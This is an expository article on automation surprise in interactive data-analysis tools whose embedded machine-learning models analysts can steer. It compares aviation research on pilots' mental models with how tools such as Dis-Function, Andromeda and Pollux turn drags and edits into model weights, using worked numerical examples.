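# Automation surprise and loss of trust when steerable machine-learning models are built into data-analysis tools

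## Steerable models inside analysis tools

Interactive data-analysis software often contains a machine-learning model, a program that fits its settings to data instead of following hand-written rules. The model may sort documents into groups or decide where points go on a map. Researchers call the combination of such models with interactive charts visual analytics. The analyst is the person who uses the tool to learn something from data, and an embedded model is a model that runs inside the tool and determines part of what the screen shows. In many tools, the analyst can also steer the embedded model while working, which means changing its parameters, inputs or goals through the tool's interface, by dragging a point, editing a group or typing an instruction. Steering gives analysts control over calculations they could not program themselves, but it also creates a new source of error, because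 they may think the model did one thing when it did another.

An analyst at a consumer-protection office might have 8,000 written complaints about parcel companies and want to know what people complain about. Her tool shows each complaint as a dot on a map, coloured by group, with a short list of typical words for each group. She opens the group labelled "refund, money, staff, rude", finds that it mixes unpaid refunds with rude counter staff, and presses a button to split it. The group splits in two, and new word lists appear. Other things on the screen may also move, depending on the tool.

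Fischer and Biemann (2026), in *Perspectives*, describe a tool like hers for humanities scholars with large text collections. The British government has another, Consult, which handles replies to public consultations, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses. According to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built the tool, Consult proposes themes for each question, officials add, edit or remove them, and Consult then assigns every response to the themes on the final list.

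### Maps, groups and topics

An analysis tool must turn complaints into numbers before it can compare them. Older tools count words and give more weight to the informative ones. Newer tools use a language model to produce an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Both methods give each complaint hundreds of numerical features or more, far too many to plot.

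A projection is a two-dimensional map of such data, designed to keep similar complaints close together. Reducing hundreds of coordinates to two loses some information, and how much depends on the data. Fischer and Biemann tested this by having a simple program guess each text's category from its neighbours on the map. With their best settings, the program was right for about 72% of newsgroup posts on 20 topics but only about 37% of song lyrics in ten genres. An analyst who judged genres by eye from the lyrics map would probably be wrong more often than right.

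Clustering sorts items into groups whose members resemble one another, without anyone defining the groups beforehand. In *Perspectives*, the algorithm leaves some documents ungrouped, and these appear as small grey dots. The tool computes groups and map positions in separate steps, so a red dot can appear among blue ones even when the software is working correctly.

A topic model is a statistical model that sorts documents into themes, each a weighted list of words. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats every document as a mixture of themes. It might describe a complaint as 70% "refund, money, bank" and 30% "driver, rude, door", whereas ordinary clustering would put the complaint in a single group.

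None of these methods has a single right answer. In their survey of the field, *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics*, Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues (2018) point out that tasks like clustering have only an informal description. Many formal models fit that description, and they are very hard to compare. The complaints, for example, can properly be sorted by company or by grievance. The best argument for steering is that the analyst knows which grouping she needs, and the data alone cannot determine it.

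### The steering loop

Traditionally, an analyst who disliked a result told a machine-learning specialist, who adjusted the model and came back later with a new version. With a steerable model, the analyst makes adjustments through the tool's display. When she acts on the display, the tool turns her action into a change in the model, recomputes, and updates the display. She then has to work out what happened before she acts again.

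Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues (2017), in *What you see is what you can change*, describe the display as a "lens" between the analyst and the model. Some actions, such as zooming in or changing a colour scheme, alter only the view, while others on the same screen trigger a recalculation. For the last step of the loop, they draw on the work of the design researcher Donald Norman. The analyst must observe the new state, interpret it and compare it with her goal. Norman calls the difficulty of doing this the "gulf of evaluation".

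Edits that look similar can affect very different numbers of documents. In *Perspectives*, merging combines two groups, while removing a group moves each of its documents to the remaining group it most resembles. If the analyst creates a group by typing a name and description, the tool moves in any document in the collection that resembles the description more than the centre of its current group. If she marks a few documents as correctly placed and presses "Refine Model", the tool retrains the model that produces the embeddings, recomputes every document's embedding and clusters the whole collection again. When the map reloads, every dot may have moved. In Fischer and Biemann's tests, this retraining generally improved the neighbour-guessing score by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

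### Why one change can move everything

Retraining is a drastic step, but a single slider can have much the same effect. Díaz, Cuadrado and Verleysen, in *A State-Space Model on Interactive Dimensionality Reduction*, used an equation from control theory to describe how a steerable projection behaves. Endert and colleagues took it over and gave the display a symbol of its own:

$$\dot{y} = f(y, u), \qquad v = g(y), \qquad u = \{x, w\}$$

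Here *y* is the internal state of the algorithm, which for a projection is the positions of all the points. The dot over *y* means its rate of change, and *v* is what the screen shows, which the tool computes from *y*. The context *u* contains the inputs that the algorithm does not change, which are the data *x* and the parameters *w*, such as how much each feature counts. In this description, the analyst steers by changing *w*, and the algorithm then changes *y*.

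It does so in small steps:

$$y(t+1) = y(t) + \Delta t \cdot f(y(t), u(t))$$

At each step the algorithm shifts the points on the map a little, usually in the direction that lowers a measure of how badly the map fits the data. When small shifts no longer improve the fit, *f* equals zero and the points stop moving. If the analyst then changes *w*, *f* may no longer be zero at the old positions, and the points move until they settle in new ones.

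To see why so many of them travel, look at how Díaz and colleagues let the analyst weight the features. In the simplest version the distance between items *i* and *j* is

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_q w_q \,(x_i^q - x_j^q)^2}$$

where *q* runs over the features. Say complaint A mentions neither refunds nor staff, B mentions refunds three times, and C mentions staff twice. With both weights at 1, A is 3 away from B and 2 away from C, so C is its nearest neighbour. The analyst moves the "staff" slider from 1 to 4. The distance from A to C becomes √(4 × 2²) = 4, the distance from A to B stays at 3, and B is now the nearest. B and C have drifted apart as well, from about 3.6 to 5. Nobody touched complaint A, yet its neighbourhood has changed.

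The 8,000 complaints form about 32 million pairs. Moving the slider changes the distance between any two complaints that differ in how often they mention staff, and the algorithm has to fit all the distances onto one flat map. Two complaints may therefore move on the map even if the slider did not change the distance between them.

Díaz and colleagues see the movement as useful. An analyst can change one weight and watch which points move to find the items that differ on that feature, though only roughly, because some points move to make room for others. They also note that the points may be able to settle into more than one map for a given context. An analyst who puts the slider back to 1 may therefore not get her old map back, because the algorithm may start from the points' current positions.

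Another equation describes the analyst. Her knowledge changes with what she already knows and what the map shows, and she sets *w* on the same basis, so she and the algorithm form one coupled system. The hope is that her knowledge grows, but the equations do not require it to include a correct idea of *f*. She sees *v* and has to guess the rest. Endert and colleagues warned that complex tools of this kind could produce automation surprise, which occurs when the system behaves unexpectedly and the person discovers that such a guess was wrong.

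### How long the analyst waits

If the map changes smoothly and fast enough, the analyst can follow a point from its old position to its new one. With a slow tool, she sees only the positions before and after the change. Endert and colleagues distinguish three ranges of response time by how the delay affects a train of thought.

When a tool responds in less than 0.1 second, the action and the response feel connected, so an analyst can move a slider back and forth and spot a trend as it appears. With longer delays, people start to lose the link between what they did and what changed on the screen, and they make more selection and typing errors.

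Delays from 0.1 second up to 2 or 3 seconds still seem tolerable for more complicated steps. For example, VAiRoma, a tool for exploring 189,000 Wikipedia articles on the history of Rome, takes 2 to 3 seconds to redraw its geographic map after the analyst picks a period and a topic. The delay did not come up when its makers evaluated the interface, perhaps because people were still thinking about the choice they had just made. This evidence is thin, and Endert and colleagues ask for further studies.

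A wait of 10 seconds or more breaks the analyst's train of thought. They suggest keeping such slow steps for moments when the analyst is about to start a new line of inquiry anyway, for instance by recomputing all the topics from a revised set of keywords. They don't assign waits between 3 and 10 seconds to any band.

Some tools in practical use are far slower than that. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that Consult took around two hours to group more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the output. At that pace, officials cannot follow changes as they happen and must judge the finished result.

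### Explicit and implicit steering

When the complaints analyst presses "split", she knows that she is giving an instruction, so this is explicit steering. Sliders, labels and rules such as "these two complaints go together" are also explicit steering. But she may not understand what the controls do. One example in Endert and colleagues is a control for weighting the mixture of eigenvectors in a principal component analysis, a standard projection method. Few complaints analysts could say what changing those weights will do. Labelling is easier to understand, but it gives her the extra work of training a model when her aim is to study complaints.

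In implicit steering, the tool learns from what the analyst does in her normal work. Sacha and colleagues' main example is ForceSPIRE, a text-analysis tool that arranges documents on a map as if springs connected them. The pull between two documents depends on the terms they share. When the analyst searches for a word or highlights a phrase, the tool changes the weights of the terms involved, which may move documents. If she highlights "missed delivery" only to find the passage again tomorrow, she may also rearrange her map.

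People's ordinary actions are ambiguous evidence of what they want. Endert and colleagues note that pressing undo can mean that the choice was wrong, or that the view was useful but led nowhere. A drag is hardly clearer, and turning it into new parameters takes more guesswork. The kind of steering also depends on what the analyst knows, because a drag is an instruction only if she knows the model will respond to it, and otherwise she is just tidying up.

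### What people change in practice

Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, coded the 184 papers that met their criteria from ten years of IEEE VIS, the main conference on visualization. In 60.3% of them, people changed the model or its data through the tool itself. In the other four in ten, people made the change elsewhere, such as in program code (12.5%), the change was only hypothetical (12%), or none was reported (15.2%).

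The largest set, 118 papers, concerns steering models under development. The most common change was to hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before the model runs, such as the number of groups (39 cases), followed by changing features (28), selecting samples (25) and editing data (20). An overlapping count covers 36 tools that let people attach or correct labels. Of these, 22 did not directly show either the true labels or the model's predictions, though a common substitute was a chart of how right and wrong predictions were distributed. Only about 15 papers in the whole collection describe a way to save, restore or manage earlier runs, so analysts will usually have to remember what their recent edits did to the model.

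These numbers reflect what tool builders chose to report. They lean towards specialists because 64.1% of the systems served only model development, and the survey excluded papers that used a model just to study another subject. The complaints analyst is a borderline case for the survey. Xing and colleagues call their results "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. That is too strong, because their coding records what people could change and did change, not whether the models or the conclusions got better.

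The clearest shift over the decade is towards typed instructions, which these tools practically never had before 2022. The survey lists 20 papers with them in its most recent group, often alongside buttons and sliders, but most of the tools offer a text box and an output with almost nothing to show why an instruction worked or failed. In the equations, a typed sentence changes the context *u* just as a slider does, but a slider has a label. In *Perspectives*, the analyst types what the map should be about before the tool draws it. Asking for sentiment instead of topics produces a different map of the same documents.

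## What counts as an automation surprise

Endert and colleagues took the term "automation surprise" from aviation, citing *Automation surprises* (1997) by Sarter, Woods and Billings. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses it for situations in which the autoflight system, the computers that can fly an airliner, surprises the crew by acting or failing to act.

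Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe describe an example in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. A controller clears an aircraft to climb to a new altitude, and the pilot dials it in. As the aircraft approaches that altitude, the system switches itself into a "capture" mode, in which further altitude entries have no effect. The controller then asks for a lower altitude. The pilot dials that in, but the aircraft keeps climbing without leveling off. Nothing has broken, but the pilot does not know, or does not remember, how the system behaves in this mode.

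A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works and what it will do next. A mismatch is a difference between what the person believes the system did or will do and what it actually does. The pilot's mismatch began when the mode changed, and the surprise came later, when the aircraft failed to level off. Woods and Sarter find a delay like this in most cases. A mismatch can start with a wrong entry, or with a mode change that the system makes on its own because of earlier entries, its internal logic or its sensor readings. The crew then keeps flying with a wrong idea of what the system is set up to do.

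Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it passes the point where the descent should have begun. By then they may have little time to recover. The information was often in the cockpit all along, so Woods and Sarter distinguish data availability, the mere presence of data, from observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to understand the data. Their example of poor observability is the small labels on the main flight display that name the current modes. One pilot told them that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it".

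### When surprises are likely

According to Woods and Sarter, the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions come together:

1. The automation acts without an immediately preceding command from a person.
2. The person's mental model has gaps.
3. The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

These conditions make surprises more likely, but they are not part of the definition. A case can lack one of them and still count.

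Mauro and colleagues measured the gaps in pilots' mental models. They wrote up five surprising events, all involving systems that were working properly, and asked airline pilots to explain the causes. Of the 202 pilots who answered, 178 gave usable responses, each covering three of the five events. In the easiest, an aircraft approaches the radio beam that leads to the runway at too sharp an angle and flies through it. Here 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. For the failed level-off the figure was 49%, and for a programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions it was 21%. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots in the results table, not percentages.)

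Rank, years of flying and flight hours made no detectable difference. Mauro and colleagues think the pilots did well when they could compare the event to flying by hand. A pilot who steers manually towards the beam at that angle will overshoot it too. Manual flying has no counterpart to a mode that ignores a new altitude, and the crew can't see the calculations behind the programmed descent. Mauro and colleagues proposed this explanation after the results were in, and it rests on only five events, but it fits them well.

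### How often pilots are surprised

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three surprises a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. The surprise led to an undesired aircraft state in under 10% of the cases the pilots described, and only one case led to damage. They expect a pilot to have a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years.

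Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods of over eight hours. Experience reduced surprises but did not improve the explanations that Mauro and colleagues collected, possibly because pilots learn to avoid troublesome features without being able to explain them. Pilots and training managers often told Woods and Sarter about cautionary notes, workarounds and functions they did not use.

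### Complacent pilots or confusing systems

Researchers disagree about why surprises happen. Parasuraman and Manzey trace the cause to the individual. A pilot who trusts the automation too much pays less attention to it, and this habit grows as long as nothing goes wrong, until the pilot loses track of the situation. In their view, the remedy is to make people more resistant to complacency.

*Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) explains surprise in terms of sensemaking, the continuous work of fitting what one observes to what one expects. A person always relies on a "frame", a partial understanding that guides where to look, and is surprised when an observation does not fit it. The person then has to extend the frame or find another. Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 pilots and collected 48 cases for a qualitative study of how this re-framing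 goes wrong. In their view, no pilot could fully understand all the systems in a modern airliner, so pilots rely on plausible local explanations. They sometimes explain an anomaly away to keep their current frame.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) tested these predictions on the Dutch survey, in which 180 pilots described their most recent surprise.

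| | Individual account | Sensemaking account | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards | May fall considerably | Need not fall | 59% reported no change, 9% a large drop |
| Who notices | An alarm or the other pilot | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves |
| Main cause | Too much trust, lost awareness | Poor knowledge of the system | 63% named "system malfunction" among the causes |

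De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking account fits on every point. The result on trust is the most useful, because it shows that people can be surprised by a system and still trust it. It does not refute the individual account, which holds only that trust may fall, and 41% of the pilots did report some loss. Pilots may have overstated how often they noticed the problem themselves, since people like to remember doing so. De Boer and Dekker consider that explanation slightly far-fetched, but a survey that relies on memory cannot rule it out.

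The evidence about causes is much weaker than the table suggests. De Boer and Dekker take "system malfunction" to mean that the pilot did not understand the system, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. This is a reasonable guess, but the pilots did not say it, and most of the support for this prediction depends on it. The paper also lists excessive trust at 12% and lost awareness at 8%, but these are shares of all 315 causes that the pilots ticked. As shares of the 180 surprises, they are 21% and 14%. Lack of knowledge is listed at 19%, and if that is a share of surprises, as the 63% is, then pilots blamed excessive trust about as often as lack of knowledge. The survey is evidence against the view that complacency causes most surprises, but it does not establish what the main cause is.

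### The argument for analysis tools

Endert and colleagues bring the concept into visual analytics in a short argument, which can be set out in steps:

1. A tool that couples machine learning with interactive charts can contain many automated components that depend on one another, each a "black box" to the analyst.
2. Some of the dependencies are hidden. Even if every component follows fixed rules, people can only sometimes deduce the behaviour of the whole from its parts.
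3. It is therefore hard to know which inputs led to a given output, and how much each contributed.
4. In earlier research on automation, interactions between tightly coupled black boxes produced surprises, because people lacked awareness of the state of the system and of the world.
5. Analysis tools can therefore produce surprises too, along with errors, complacency and new demands on attention.

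The first three steps describe many tools fairly well. Retraining in *Perspectives*, or even moving the single "staff" slider, can affect complaints the analyst has not touched.

The analogy between cockpits and analysis tools wrongly relies on tight coupling, which is not one of Woods and Sarter's three conditions for automation surprise. They think that better feedback can make up for greater complexity, so a complex tool need not surprise analysts who can see what it is doing. The analogy works only if analysis tools meet the three conditions, and Endert and colleagues discuss only feedback at any length. Following Norman, they ask that people be able to see whether the system carried out an instruction correctly and what else it did that they had not intended.

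They also cite no measurement of automation surprise among analysts. The studies in that part of their survey are a focus group with 20 intelligence analysts and think-aloud sessions with six analysts and six librarians. These studies examine how people reason, for example how they develop a tentative story about the data into an argument that can withstand questioning. The researchers did not count how often a tool did something its operator had not expected. The claim that these tools can lead to automation surprise is therefore a hypothesis, though a sensible one.

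Some support comes from outside aviation. Woods and Sarter report the same patterns among physicians who use computer-based systems in critical care. Decision Research expects its work on pilots, *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, to have implications wherever people use intelligent or "quasi-intelligent" computer systems. But critical care is closer to the cockpit than text analysis is, because a patient's condition can reveal that a machine is doing something unexpected.

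### How well the conditions carry over

An embedded model usually acts in response to a command, as when the complaints analyst presses "split" and the group splits. The condition that automation acts without an immediately preceding command therefore seems to fail in the ordinary case, and it holds mainly in three other cases.

The most common automation surprise is probably the side effect, where an analyst asks for a change to one group and dots elsewhere move too. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) describes MutualRanker, a tool that finds important blogs, users and hashtags in microblog data. It links them in a graph and spreads each adjustment through the whole graph, so correcting one item can change the ranking of items the analyst never looked at.

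Background retraining is another case. *Speculative Execution for Guided Visual Analytics* (2019) discusses labelling tools in which the analyst labels a few items by clicking or dragging, which repeatedly triggers the model to retrain. After retraining, the model's predictions may switch for items she did not label. In some sense she caused the change, but she was thinking about one item when her action may have affected the predictions for hundreds.

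Implicit steering fits the condition best, because the analyst may not know she has given a command. Language-model assistants that work for long stretches on one instruction also fit it well.

Aviation does not meet this condition either, if it is read strictly. In all five events that Mauro and colleagues used, the pilot had entered or programmed something before the system did something unexpected, and the crew was wrong about what the command would do. So the concept can also apply to tools that analysts steer. Their steering suggests that they will mostly be surprised by how far a command reached, and less often by a machine that starts to act on its own.

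Gaps in the analyst's mental model are the condition most likely to be met. Airline pilots train on their systems and return for refresher courses, yet only about half of them could explain the failed level-off. Analysts are unlikely to do better with an embedding model they started using last week. If the comparison with manual flying also holds for analysis, commands that don't resemble any manual task should cause more trouble than those that do. An analyst can guess what a sensible split of a group would look like, because splitting a group is like sorting a pile of letters in two, but she has no similar experience to help her predict the result of retraining the model behind the embeddings.

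Feedback is harder to judge because an analysis tool gives so much of it. The whole screen may change after every edit. In Woods and Sarter's terms, plenty of data is available but observability is low. The analyst sees that 600 dots have moved, but has to work out for herself which moved because of her edit and which were shifted only to make room for others.

The larger difference from the cockpit is that the analyst has no independent instrument to reveal a mismatch. A pilot with a target of 9,000 feet can see that the altimeter reads 9,400, and that reading does not depend on what the autopilot was trying to do. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), a paper in a journal of cognitive engineering, revives an old warning about automation whose actions are right for its model of the world when the world is in fact different. In flight, the difference eventually shows in the aircraft's path.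 An analysis tool displays the model's version of the data, so a wrong grouping looks as tidy as a right one.

The analyst can still check by reading. If she opens ten complaints from the new "rude staff" group and finds that six are about refunds, she can see that something is wrong, much as a pilot can from an altimeter. But this check is slow and optional. The finding that 89% of pilots noticed their latest surprise themselves is weak evidence about analysts, because the pilots could notice it from the aircraft's behavior.

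In one respect, the analyst is better off than a flight crew. Woods and Sarter observe that clumsy automation demands the most from people when they are busiest, and a crew cannot stop the aircraft to think. An analyst can usually leave the map as it is and return to it later. If she discovers a mismatch, she has time to correct it, unless she has already sent the report.

### Surprises that do not count, and some that do

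Analysts often see things they didn't expect, and a tool that never surprised them would be of little use. Under Woods and Sarter's definition, an unexpected event is an automation surprise when the person was wrong about the system.

Suppose the split produces a group of complaints about drivers who photograph a parcel on the wrong doorstep. The analyst had no idea this was common, but the complaints do describe it, and "split" did what she expected. Her surprise is about parcel companies rather than the model, so it is a discovery of the kind the tool is meant to help her make.

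At first she may be unable to tell this apart from a mismatch, since an unexpected group appears on the screen in both cases. Rankin and colleagues adapted a model of sensemaking by Klein and others, which Endert and colleagues also use to describe how analysts revise their understanding of data. In the model's terms, a surprised pilot mostly has to question one frame, about the aircraft and its systems. The analyst has one frame about the complaints and another about the tool, and an unexpected group can be evidence against either. She throws away a finding if she wrongly attributes the group to the tool, and may report a pattern that only the algorithm produced if she wrongly attributes it to the data. Reading the complaints will settle many of these cases but not all, because an arbitrary setting can determine the borders of a group of real complaints.

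A new random seed can also change a model's output. Many clustering, projection and topic-model algorithms start from random values set by the seed, so the same data and settings can give different groups or a different map when the seed changes. For an analyst who knows this, a changed map is a nuisance but not a mismatch. Another analyst might add one word to a topic and see three other topics change because the tool reran the model with a new seed. If she concludes that her word caused the changes, there is a mismatch, because she is wrong about what the model did. She has an automation surprise only when she discovers her mistake, for example by rerunning the model without any edit and seeing topics change again.

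A model error is not always an automation surprise. A tool may file "Wonderful service, only three weeks late" under praise. An analyst who knows that such models misclassify sarcasm will move the complaint without being surprised, because she expected this kind of error. A model can also classify a complaint correctly for a reason she did not expect, which reveals a gap in her understanding of the model. Accuracy and surprise therefore have to be counted separately. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since people do not always recall what they know in time. One pilot in the Dutch survey described an aircraft that turned back towards the start of an approach after he had programmed a new one. He knew why it did so, but it still surprised him for a fraction of a second.

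Reports of malfunctions are harder to interpret for analysis tools than for aircraft. De Boer and Dekker could assume that most reported malfunctions were misunderstandings, because aircraft systems go through strict certification. Research prototypes are not certified, so an analyst who thinks the tool is broken may well be right. A bug still fits the definition of an automation surprise, because the system did something the analyst did not expect, but it needs a repair, and a better explanation would not help. Mauro and colleagues avoided this problem by using only events in which the system worked as designed, and a study of analysts would need a similar rule to measure misunderstanding.

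A mismatch that the analyst never discovers is not an automation surprise, however much damage it does. If she goes on believing that the added word changed the three topics, she isn't surprised and has nothing to report in a survey. Counting surprises is therefore a poor way to measure a tool's quality. A tool that hides its side effects could produce fewer surprises than one that shows them clearly, even though its analysts would be wrong more often.

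## How the tool works out what the analyst meant

A mismatch can begin before the model recomputes anything. The tool has to translate the analyst's on-screen action into new parameters, and often several sets of parameters would fit. There is little doubt about what she wants when she presses "split" on a group, but a lot when she drags a complaint across the map, because the tool receives only its old and new positions.

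Endert, Fiaux and North (2012), in *Semantic Interaction for Visual Text Analytics*, introduced the name semantic interaction for this kind of steering, where the analyst searches, highlights and moves documents and the software works out the parameters. Their prototype was ForceSPIRE, the tool that arranges documents as if springs connected them. Each term in the documents has an importance value, and the values add up to 1. When the analyst searches for a term, highlights it or writes it in a note, ForceSPIRE raises its value by 10% and takes the same amount away from the other terms. If she uses a term ten times in a row, its value rises to about 2.6 times the original.

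ForceSPIRE calculates which changes are consistent with what the analyst did. Endert, Fiaux and North do not claim that it can judge her intent accurately, and they consider it "arguably impossible" to recover the intuition that made her highlight a phrase. Sacha and colleagues list the general task of turning simple actions on a display into suitable changes to a model among the field's open problems.

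### From a drag to a set of weights

Dis-Function, a prototype from Tufts University, learns a distance function, the rule that determines how different two items are, from the points an analyst drags. The procedure that Brown, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Dis-Function*, describe can be set out in five steps:

1. The tool gives every feature the same weight, calculates the distance between every two items and draws a map.
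2. The analyst marks two sets of points and drags them closer together or further apart.
3. She presses a button. For each pair with one point in each set, the tool divides the new distance on the screen by the old one. A ratio below 1 means "more alike than you had them". Every other pair gets a ratio of 1, which means "leave as it was".
4. The tool searches for the feature weights that come closest to all these ratios.
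5. It redraws the map with the new weights.

The third step already relies on a guess that the analyst is content with every pair she left alone. On a map of 8,000 complaints, that would be nearly all of the 32 million pairs, and she can't have thought about more than a few.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose an analyst has a map of rental flats with two features, price and size, measured on comparable scales. As with the "staff" slider, the squared distance between two flats is a weighted sum of squared differences, but here the tool works out the weights from the distances. Flats A and B differ by 2 on price only, and A and C differ by 2 on size only. Both weights are 0.5, so A is √(0.5 × 2²) ≈ 1.41 from both B and C.

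The analyst drags A towards B, and the tool fits weights of 0.1 for price and 0.9 for size. The distance from A to B falls to √(0.1 × 2²) ≈ 0.63, as she wanted. But the distance from A to C, a pair she never touched, rises to √(0.9 × 2²) ≈ 1.90. B and C stay 2 apart because the drop in the price weight and the rise in the size weight cancel out for them.

The analyst may only have meant that flats A and B would suit the same tenant, but the new weights make size matter a great deal and price hardly at all for every flat in the collection.

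A and C move apart in this example because the two weights have to add up to 1. Dis-Function's formula does not fix the total, but it has a similar effect:

$$\Theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i<j} L_{ij}\,\bigl(D_{ij}(\Theta) - U_{ij}\,D_{ij}(\Theta_{\text{old}})\bigr)^2$$

Here Θ is the list of weights, *D* is the distance between items *i* and *j*, and *U* is the ratio from the third step. The factor *L* is 1 for untouched pairs and larger for pairs the analyst moved, so that a few drags can still affect the result when there are thousands of untouched pairs. Brown and colleagues call this factor "somewhat ad hoc". They also leave the square root out of *D*, which changes the numbers a little.

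If the analyst drags A to a fifth of its old distance from B, the formula gives price a weight of about 0.14 and size about 0.68. Size gains weight, although the drag did not involve size, because lowering the price weight alone would bring B and C closer together, which the formula penalises.

### One drag, many weights

With two features and a fixed total, only one pair of weights produces the distance the analyst asked for. If the flats have a third feature, age, and A and B differ by 2 on both price and age, their squared distance is 4 × (price weight + age weight). Any price and age weights that add up to 0.1 then put them 0.63 apart and fit the drag equally well.

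The splits produce different maps, though, and the drag gives no reason to prefer one over another. If a flat, D, differs from A only on price, again by 2, then giving price the whole 0.1 puts D 0.63 from A, as far away as B is. Giving it all to age puts D on top of A, and an even split puts D 0.45 away.

Real data sets leave far more room for ambiguity. An animal data set used in several studies of such tools has 85 features. If an analyst drags one animal next to another and the tool looks only at that pair, it has to fit 85 weights from one distance. She would have to place 14 animals, which make 91 pairs, to give the tool more distances than weights.

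Tools choose among the possible weights in different ways. Dis-Function favours the ones that disturb the untouched pairs least. Andromeda, a similar tool from Virginia Tech, fits its weights only to points the analyst has moved or highlighted (Wang, Wenskovitch and colleagues, 2021, *Bridging cognitive gaps between user and model in interactive dimension reduction*). When several sets of weights fit those points equally well, the set it picks probably depends on details of the search, such as where it starts. The analyst sees only one map, with no sign that others would have fitted as well.

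Sometimes no weighting of the recorded attributes can express the analyst's reason for a move. She may drag A towards B because the two flats have the same landlord, when the data records only price, size and age. The tool will still return a weighting of those three, and she will have a map that appears to confirm her idea but groups the flats by something else.

Pushing points apart is harder to interpret than pulling them together because, as Brown and colleagues point out, two points can approach each other in only one direction but can separate in any. When people separated groups in Dis-Function, the tool occasionally rearranged the whole map so that it was hard to relate to the old one. Brown and colleagues advise analysts to avoid pushing points apart in most cases, and instead to pull one group towards points far from the other, then do the same with the second group. This works,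 but the analyst has to learn to phrase her request in the way the formula handles best, and the tool was meant to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

### Moved relative to what?

The flats example assumed that the analyst moved A relative to B, but on a real map the tool can't determine even that. Wenskovitch, Dowling and North (2024), in *Toward Addressing Ambiguous Interactions and Inferring User Intent*, call this the "with respect to what" problem, a name from earlier work on Andromeda. In their example, an analyst drags the grizzly bear out of one group of animals and into another, near the lion. She could mean that the bear is unlike its old neighbours or like its new ones. She could be comparing it with the lion alone, the nearest few animals, the whole group or everything on the map.

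Novices who used Andromeda often assumed that the tool would take into account points they had not highlighted. Wang and colleagues describe someone who drags the zebra away from the giraffe and towards the rabbit, to show that it is more like the rabbit. The instruction is sensible, but unless the user also highlights the giraffe and the rabbit, the tool counts only the zebra, and a single point has no distances to fit.

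The tool can use a rule to fill in the missing reference points. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe a version of Andromeda that automatically selects the point nearest to where the moved point started and all points within a set radius of where it ends up. When an analyst moved the beaver towards the whales, the tool added the polar bear, which had been the beaver's nearest neighbour, and two whales. She then added the wolf to mark the contrast between land and water animals. Such defaults save work, but the automatically selected points become part of the analyst's instruction even if she doesn't notice them.

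The same novices also wanted to read the map's axes as features. An analyst who thinks flats further to the right are more expensive may drag one to the right to correct its price. Andromeda uses only the distances between points, so the model treats a move to the right the same as any other move that produces the same distances.

### When the tool chains two models

Wenskovitch and North (2017), in *Observation-Level Interaction with Clustering and Dimension Reduction Algorithms*, proposed drawing the clusters on the map as explicit targets, which seems to make the analyst's intent clearer. If she drops the bear inside the outline marked "predators", the tool can link the move to a specific group. But the tool now contains two models, a projection and a clustering, and has to work out which one she meant to change.

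The order in which projection and clustering run affects whether a change to one alters the other. Castor projects the data first and then clusters the points on the finished map, so changing the weights moves the points and can change their groups. Pollux clusters the full data first and then arranges the groups on the map. iVisClustering runs both steps separately on the full data, so changing the layout does not change the groups.

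An edit travels through the chain backwards. If the tool counts both the bear's new group and its new position, it adjusts the weights *w* twice before it redraws anything:

$$w \;\xrightarrow{\text{new group}}\; w' \;\xrightarrow{\text{new position}}\; w''$$

Wenskovitch and colleagues made three nearly identical drags in Pollux, setting the tool to interpret each one differently. The data covered 49 animals, which Pollux had sorted into six groups.

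| Meaning assigned to the drag | Model that adjusts the weights | Most important features afterwards | Untouched animals that changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grizzly bear is a predator | Clustering | Hunter, domestic, fierce | Rat, raccoon and weasel left the predators; the polar bear joined a group with many aquatic animals |
| The grizzly bear is like the lion | Projection | Meat teeth, furry, fierce | Rat left the predators |
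| It is a predator, and more like the lion than the fox | Both | Big, paws, hunter | Rat, raccoon, weasel and fox left the predators; the polar bear joined them |

The analyst touched only the grizzly bear, but the tool also put the polar bear with either sea creatures or lions, depending on a setting she could not see.

Wenskovitch and colleagues judge that the tool responded well to the first two intentions. The features it favoured do look sensible, but the groups are less convincing. The first interpretation was meant to capture "predator", yet it grouped the polar bear, a predator, with the aquatic animals.

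They repeated the exercise with American states by dragging Pennsylvania towards New York. When the drag meant "this is a high-population state", Florida and Illinois joined the group too. When it meant "this is like New York", no other state changed group. When it meant both, Illinois, Ohio and Michigan joined while Florida stayed out, because the shares of farmland and of residents over 65 had become important. An analyst who was thinking about population had no reason to expect farmland to matter.

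The tool's makers ran these demonstrations, using one drag per data set, and they say a proper study would need 20 to 30 participants. The demonstrations show that one gesture can produce visibly different groups, but they don't show how often this misleads anyone.

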